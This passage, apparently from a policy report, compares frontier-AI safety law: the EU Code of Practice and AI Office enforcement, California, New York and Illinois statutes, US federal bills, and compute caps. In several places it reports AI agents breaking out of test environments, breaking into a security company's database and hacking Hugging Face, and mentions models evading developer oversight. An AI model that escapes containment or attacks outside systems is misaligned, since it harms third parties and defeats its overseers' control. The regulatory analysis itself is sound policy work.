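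Some of these duties do not apply when a model is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed. Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and then builds a smaller, cheaper one. The new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" for biological weapons if three conditions hold: the company foresees no materially different scenario for that risk; the new model scores no higher on up-to-date quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk; and no known difference between the models would make the new one materially more dangerous. The company then doesn't need external evaluators for that risk.

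The exemption applies to one risk at a time. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could more easily be exempt for biology than for cyberattacks. It differed only modestly from the older Mythos 5.1 in biology, but matched or beat it on every published cyberattack test.

If a benchmark such as Cybench is saturated, meaning that models already score near the maximum, a new model could be more dangerous than its predecessor without scoring noticeably higher. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude saturated ones, but someone still has to notice when a benchmark becomes saturated.

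The older model must usually have gone through the full assessment itself, unless it was released before the Code appeared. For example, Anthropic could use Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as a reference for a later model without having fully assessed Opus 4, provided that it had sufficient information about Opus 4 and no reason to think that model's risks unacceptable. This exception matters less each year, because few new frontier models are as weak as those of early 2025. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

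### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, possibly with access to source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that a company can be fined merely for refusing an information request.

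The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and came a few weeks after the summer's incidents at leading AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in the EU, had found supervisors very cooperative before the requests.

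On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

In October, journalists learned that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies, but said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models and dealt with security, external evaluation and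 monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

These requests are the mildest of the Commission's powers, but they could settle whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as raising doubts about this. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority.

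The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The exercises in Anthropic's incidents became real-world tests only by accident, since the developer had meant them to stay contained.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Once a model is on the market, its provider has to assess what it might do, and an earlier test in which the model attacked a real company is plainly relevant evidence. Even if the exclusion protects the test, it is hard to see why the provider could withhold the result. The argument is weakest for a model that its developer never releases or uses to provide a service.

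The Code also requires signatories to report incidents within two days if their model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. These deadlines are useful only if companies look for incidents, so the Code requires companies to have methods for finding them. Anthropic, for example, discovered some of its models' attacks only by searching old transcripts.

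Enforcement will also depend on expertise. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 people have to supervise every provider of a model with systemic risk, so the office needs outside help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and can consult a panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, monitoring and AI systems that improve themselves.

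The office is also working out what kind of evaluators it wants. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The office used the Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts about embedded evaluations, an arrangement like METR's recent work inside Anthropic.

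### California

The US state laws require less. In a comparison covering the period to June 2026, CSIS found that the most pro-regulatory state proposals had made little progress, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, became the model for these laws.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft. The definition excludes mass political manipulation, which the EU's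 Code covers.

The definition also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form outside an AI model. A developer might use this exclusion to dismiss a high score on a test of published virology. The exclusion would be harder to apply to a model that troubleshoots a novice's failed experiment, because the model's advice depends on what went wrong in that laboratory.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security and risks from internal use. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore raise a threshold that a new model is about to cross, as long as it publishes its reasons.

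The transparency report for each new model summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

A developer must send the state a summary of internal risk every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. Officials can keep these summaries confidential. They have no routine power to inspect the model or the underlying test records, so they depend on what the developer tells them, on whistleblowers (whom the law protects), and on what the attorney general can obtain in an investigation or lawsuit.

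Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents much more narrowly than the EU does. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database, nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had been hiding anything. A developer would probably not have had to report this under SB 53, whereas a signatory to the EU's Code could have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

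SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company that claims to have tested a model without safeguards when it never did clearly violates the law. A violation would be harder to prove if a company truthfully reported that its model was below a threshold but left out how close it came.

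The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. For the largest developers, bad publicity or a lost government contract would probably cost more than the fine.

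SB 53 sets no minimum standard for elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's capabilities during testing. A developer that tests a model with one simple prompt and reports this accurately has not broken the law, unless it promised more in its framework. The developer also decides what to do about an inconclusive test. It must review its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but does not have to show anyone that the remaining risk is acceptable. The statute avoids the problem of opaque internals by requiring only the developer's own account of its assessments, although the framework must address the possibility of a model getting around oversight inside the company.

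### New York

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace most of it with text close to California's. The amendments became law in March 2026.

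The amended act therefore requires the same kind of framework, transparency report and summaries of internal risk, and similarly bans misleading statements. It differs mainly in supervision. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive the reports. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and contribute to its costs. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

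The amendments removed the two provisions that would have helped most with doubtful test results. An expert could have used the first, records that let outsiders repeat a test, to discover that the developer had barely tried to bring out the model's abilities. Under the second, a ban on unreasonable risk, a developer with an inconclusive result would have had to defend releasing the model. That defence would have been hard to judge, because the bill gave no measure of what was unreasonable and nobody could have settled the matter by examining the model's internals.

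New York's office can make rules, so it may be able to fill part of this gap, for example by asking developers to describe how they elicited a model's abilities. But a rule that set a minimum standard for testing would go well beyond the disclosures the act requires, and a developer would have good reason to challenge it in court.

### Illinois

Illinois copied most of this framework and added a yearly independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond California and New York, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first such requirement in the United States. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, state disclosure statements and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, and the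 duties to have a framework and an audit begin in January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor each year that has experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and reports, describes any material departures, and assesses whether senior staff have enough authority to make the safety rules work.

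The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can request the report, but the Illinois bill allows the developer to redact their copy too. The auditor may therefore see information that is withheld from the officials who have to act on the findings. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office receives the unredacted model report.

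Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The bill does not define "financial interest", so people could dispute whether the term covers the money that consulting firms such as Accenture earn by helping clients adopt AI.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks a company's conduct against the company's own promises. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test a version of its model that does not refuse requests, give it ten attempts at each task and apply stronger safeguards if it scores above 50%. The auditor can check the records to see whether the developer did so. If the developer promises only "appropriate" elicitation, the auditor has very little to check, which gives developers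 another reason to keep their commitments vague.

The auditor does not have to test any models. It could discover that a developer ignored an inconclusive result in breach of the developer's framework, but it has no authority to decide how much evidence is enough. It also cannot determine what a model can do from the model's weights any better than the developer can. The audit can establish whether a company generally follows its procedures, but because it is annual, it will come too late for most release decisions.

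The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. These penalties apply to a missing audit, a misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow the framework. The state's emergency management agency can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. As in New York, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

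Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. A researcher could use these files to compare how often companies involve outside evaluators, or to notice when a test in one model's report is missing from the next. The summaries would still contain only what each developer chose to measure.

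### South Korea and other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Under Article 32, the operator of a covered AI system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not list catastrophic harms as California's law does. It therefore covers a wider range of risks, but does not specifically require operators to test whether a system can help with weapons.

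The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to correct it. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The Act sets no direct fine for a poor risk assessment, so a company would normally be fined for one only after ignoring an order. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines. A fine of this size would hardly matter to a frontier developer, though an order to suspend its service might.

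Article 32 does not cover how testers should elicit a model's abilities, what they should conclude from an unclear result, or whether anyone must examine the model's internals. The ministry could address these matters in the detailed requirements it sets. This makes the Korean rules easier to update than a statute, but the strength of the duty depends largely on the ministry.

Duties like these are still rare elsewhere, as the survey by Schwab and colleagues showed. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and has no penalties for developers. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. China requires security assessments of many generative AI services before they open to the public. However, its 2023 rules on these services mainly cover prohibited content, personal data and training material, and do not require developers to test whether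 a model could help someone build a weapon.

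## Proposed laws and voluntary commitments in the United States

No federal statute requires an American developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The closest thing to a national rule is a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Members of Congress have proposed several binding laws, and legislators in California and Massachusetts want to go beyond what any state now requires.

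### The White House accord

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but are not among the six.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight in the accord. Judging by the deadlines that followed, these are technical controls on the models, a safety team inside each company, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies also agreed to guard against unintended access to systems, the failure behind the summer's incidents.

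The accord itself gave no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December with the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
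| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. An audit of that length that began on December 31 would end in mid-March, so the board committees would not have an outside audit for their January reviews.

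The standards due in January are internal, so one company could meet the deadline by promising to test every model with its refusals removed, and another by promising only to run a fixed set of questions on the public version. None of the five commitments specifies what an auditor may see, whether the auditor will test models or only check the company's records, or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings.

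A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord, but it might face one indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, although it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Copying the accord's promises into that framework would make them enforceable in California, so a cautious legal department would probably leave them out.

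Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and the White House has been considering whether to make the accord's commitments legally binding. For now, the accord is useful mainly because it commits companies to having an auditor at all. Illinois is the only state that requires large developers to hire one, and its requirement begins in January 2028.

### The bills and drafts in Congress

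The FRONTIER Act was the first of the year's main federal bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It developed one part of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that the two had released in June. Trahan has since revised the bill.

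Two stronger proposals followed in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

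An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing frontier models. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October.

| Proposal | Status | Who evaluates | Who could stop a model | State laws on frontier AI |
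|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Company team and outside auditor | Only the company | Unaffected |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | House bill | Independent evaluators who meet federal requirements | Federal officials, by suspending development or deployment | Overridden on audits, incidents and risk disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | Evaluation system under a Commerce regulator | The government, without binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws survive |
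| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Evaluation system under a Commerce regulator | The government, by withholding approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The government, in an emergency | Stronger laws survive |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Department of Energy | Automatic bar on developers that do not take part | No override |
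| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Overridden |

None of these is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals, and may change them first.

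### Who would do the testing

Under the state laws in force, the developer tests its own model and outsiders read its account of the results. Every federal proposal in the table would involve a party other than the developer, but the proposals differ in how independent that party would be.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The evaluators would examine a company's models and practices, and would have to meet standards and hold a licence. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, welcomed the bill in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. He argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, but that a competitive market of verifiers can if the verifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes.

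Anthropic's draft also depends on a market of evaluators, but does not require them to be licensed. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

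Bullock's prediction is plausible. Suppose one evaluator needs eight weeks and catches 80% of serious flaws, while another needs one week and catches 20%. If the law accepts either report, a developer that hires the careful evaluator gives its competitors a seven-week lead and learns about more problems it must fix. Licensing evaluators changes this only if the licensing body checks their work and removes the lax ones. It would need to do so before a disaster exposed them, because catastrophic failures are too rare to show which evaluators do good work.

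The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies instead of relying on the market. Evaluators who work on site can examine unreleased models and follow incidents as they unfold, as METR's staff at Anthropic have been able to do. If the government employs them, the developer also has no contract to withdraw. Evaluators would be hard to find, however, because the government would be hiring from the same small field as the companies and their new auditors.

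Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Department of Energy run the tests, some of them classified. The department already oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so unlike most private evaluators, it can handle tests that use secret information about weapons. The bill calls for adversarial testers with skills and resources comparable to those of real attackers, much as the EU's Code does. Developers would have to hand over material such as code, training data and weights on request.

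Having an outsider run the test instead of the developer does not settle what counts as passing. The revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, sets no binding federal safety standards. An official could still block a dangerous model under the bill, but a developer could not look up in advance which test result would lead to a block.

### Who could stop a model, and on what finding

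The proposals differ most in how they treat inconclusive tests. For example, after testing a new model on biology, a developer's experts might disagree about whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist. A milder disagreement of this kind occurred with Mythos 5.1.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model until the government approved it. Doubt would delay the release, giving the developer a strong reason to produce better evidence. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

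According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model's development or deployment. In cases of doubt, the developer could proceed unless an official acted. The power over development matters because it would cover models that a company uses only internally. California's current law gives no one a comparable power.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe their emergency power more narrowly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the power would apply when a model poses a serious and immediate danger. That would cover a model that was attacking outside systems, but probably not one that biologists disagree about because of what someone might do with it next year. For cases like that, the draft relies on its other measures, which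 include safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company like the security firm whose database Mythos 5 broke into could seek compensation.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced model unless it takes part in the government's testing. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the bill does not set a score that the model must reach. A developer that cooperated and got an alarming result could still release the model, unless Congress adopted the permanent rules that the department would propose under the bill.

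Of these proposals, Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. American courts usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings, so this would be a change. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

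Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This omission matters less than the lack of deference, since the department's whole case would be about that harm. Suppose officials and evaluators agree that a model has a 30% chance of substantially helping someone build a novel weapon. A judge applying the usual civil test of "more likely than not" would allow the release, while an official under the MONITOR Act could refuse approval.

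Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Hashim describes the company as protecting itself from a capricious executive branch that has targeted it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the July FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

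### State laws and starting dates

Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, has dominated the debate in Washington. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state laws. Policy Gradients describes it as taking precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Hashim reads it as displacing existing laws too, including those of California, New York and Illinois. On that reading, one federal system with licensed evaluators and a power to suspend models would have replaced three similar state disclosure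 laws. That might have been better for safety, depending on how willing officials were to suspend models.

Anthropic's draft would have displaced the same state laws but offered much less in return. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model, so only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now.

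By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act sets minimum requirements that states may add to. Maloy, its only Republican backer, wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards. Developers would then have to satisfy both the federal regulator and the strictest state.

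Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if the next Congress passed the bill in its first week, they would not apply until July 2028. Anthropic released three leading models in ten weeks this autumn. A regulator needs time to hire staff and write tests, but a law with such a long delay should let it revise those tests quickly, because models may already score near the maximum on the tests the bill's sponsors had in mind.

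### Stronger duties in Massachusetts and California

The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent evaluation of frontier models. The requirement is not yet law because a conference committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate a common text, has not reached agreement. If the committee does not finish before the legislature's two-year session ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

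California's Senate Bill 813, which concerns outside evaluators, became law on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). CalMatters reported that the June version of the bill gave a state agency until January 1, 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". The six companies in the White House accord must choose their auditors a year before that date.

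Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, would rewrite SB 53, California's current law on frontier AI. The bill's official summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about those incidents therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

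| | SB 53 (law) | AB 1 (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Strongest duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Summary due by deployment | Due before internal use and before release |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers |
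| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| State power to intervene | Penalties through the courts | Also emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services |

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the lower computation threshold, based on a reading of the bill's text. The spending test would cover well-funded companies with little revenue.

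AB 1's biggest change would be to require developers to assess a model's risk before using it internally. The bill's drafters will have to define when internal use begins. Counting every partly trained version would mean assessing models continuously, but counting only the finished model could let a company use its most capable experimental versions for months before assessing the risk.

California would assign the evaluators, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. This addresses Bullock's objection to Anthropic's draft and goes further than Illinois, where the developer hires its own auditor. But it also makes the state responsible for the evaluators' quality, because a developer could not replace unqualified ones.

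AB 1 would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to include losses of control like those of the summer. A developer would have one day to report an event like Mythos 5's break-in at the security company, which SB 53 probably did not cover.

California's Office of Emergency Services could use an emergency order to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one. At present the state's main recourse is a lawsuit, which can punish a company afterwards but is a slow way to stop an attack in progress. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, recently sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor models during testing and that its agents hacked Hugging Face as a result.

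Bonta is sponsoring AB 1, and the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, so the bill starts with powerful support. The legislature begins its main work for the session on January 4, 2027. If it passes the bill that year and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, signs it, the law would normally take effect on January 1, 2028.

### Limits on the pace of development

All of these proposals, except for one power in the SAFE AI Act, depend on someone finding out what a model can do and acting on the result. Senator Josh Becker introduced California's Senate Bill 27 (SB 27) on the same day as AB 1. The bill, which has also not become law, would instead regulate how fast companies build more capable models.

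Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the Office of Emergency Services could then limit computing used for more capable systems, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. Before taking any of these steps, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving developers and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

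A regulator can enforce a limit on computing power without understanding what is inside a model. Inspectors can count chips and check usage logs, and a model cannot lower the count by recognising that it is being tested. The limit would also apply to a model that passed every test, which people who distrust the tests would welcome but those who trust them would consider unjustified.

Deciding which computing goes toward reducing risk would be harder than measuring how much is used. A training run that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may both reduce risk and make the model more capable. A company required to devote 20% of its computing to reducing risk would have a strong incentive to count such runs toward the 20%, and the evaluators would need to know the research well enough to object.

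A cap set as a share of a developer's computing also weakens as the total grows. Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses 600,000 of them for research and development. A 30% cap would cut that to 300,000. If its stock of chips then grew 2.6 times in a year, as the world's AI computing capacity recently did, 30% would be 780,000 chips, more than the developer used before the cap. To hold research at 300,000 chips, the state would have to lower the cap to about 11.5%. Quarterly adjustments would allow this if officials were willing to keep lowering it. The developer could also raise its allowance by buying chips to serve customers, since those chips count towards the total.

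Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of such proportional caps, but supported other parts of it. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the two bills. Mowshowitz endorses both, but would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI systems might soon build better AI systems with little human help, possibly within a year.

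Delaying the internal use of new models may matter more than the caps, because a model can speed up research even if the company never releases it. If a developer had to wait three months before using each new model to build the next, each model would start contributing to its successor at least three months later. The delay would also hinder safety researchers unless the rules let them use the model sooner.

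Mowshowitz says the bill could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and could even set absolute limits on them. Such limits would require measuring capabilities, a problem that a cap on computing avoids. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so a state with a limit of 1.5 times could have found the company either in compliance or in breach. The SAFE AI Act would face the same problem, because it would let the federal government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

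Other California legislators proposed a moratorium in Senate Bill 11, introduced on the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package introduced that day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for shutting down unsafe systems in an emergency.

In September, members of Congress including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The department would have to decide whether a planned model would be superintelligent, though not whether a superintelligent model was safe. Developers cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear in their next model, so the department would have to choose between limiting computing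 and testing models during training. A conservative limit on computing would also stop some models that posed no such danger, while tests might detect a superintelligent model only once it existed.

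## Choosing between disclosure, binding standards, approval before release and liability

Legislators have to define a breach of a developer's duty by something people can observe, which could be the developer's account of its own work, a score on a test, an official's permission, or harm that has already happened. If they simply banned the release of any model that helps someone commit mass murder, no developer could be sure of complying, because nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. Regulators couldn't check compliance in advance either, because nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave.

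### One attack under four designs

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to add strong safeguards to any model that completes half of a set of hacking exercises. Its new model completes 40%. The developer publishes the result and releases the model with ordinary safeguards. Four months later, a criminal group connects the model to better software tools than the testers used. With those tools, the model would have completed 70%. The group shuts down a hospital network, and 60 patients die.

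| Design | Question after the attack | Likely answer | Who bears the doubt when tests are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did the developer follow its framework and describe its tests truthfully? | Yes, so there was no breach | The public |
| Binding standards | Did the model meet the government's test? | Depends on the tools the test required | The public or the developer, depending on the safety margin |
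| Approval before release | Should the regulator have refused permission? | Depends on what it knew about the tools | The developer, which has to wait |
| Liability | Did the developer take reasonable care? Under strict liability, did its model cause the harm? | Depends on what better tests would have cost; under strict liability, probably yes | The victims, unless they win in court |

Under a disclosure law such as California's, the state would have a case if the developer had promised to match attackers' tools, or had left out a second run in which the model completed 60%. A developer therefore does best by reporting accurately and promising little. The law firm Akerman describes the approach as "buyer beware", since the public has to judge what the developer publishes. Disclosure still gives the public some benefit, because a hospital's security staff could have read that the testers used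 only basic tools and prepared for worse attacks than the test suggested.

With a binding standard, the government chooses the test. If the standard requires a score below 50% with basic tools, the developer complied, and the deaths show that the standard was too weak. If it requires testing with tools as good as a capable attacker's, the model fails, but lawyers can argue about which tools those are. A precise standard is easier to enforce, but a developer can meet it with a dangerous model and has good reason to focus on the exact test.

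Requiring approval before release, as under the MONITOR Act, gives the developer a reason to produce persuasive evidence. It can also make a regulator too cautious. People would blame officials for 60 deaths after an approval, but few would notice the hospitals that a delayed model could have helped to defend. Approval may also protect the developer from liability. American courts bar many injury claims over medical devices that passed the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, but often allow claims that a brand-name drug had inadequate warnings. Legislators would have to decide which approach to copy for AI.

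Under liability, the patients' families would sue. To prove negligence, they would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Some American judges express this as a comparison in which a developer should have taken a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

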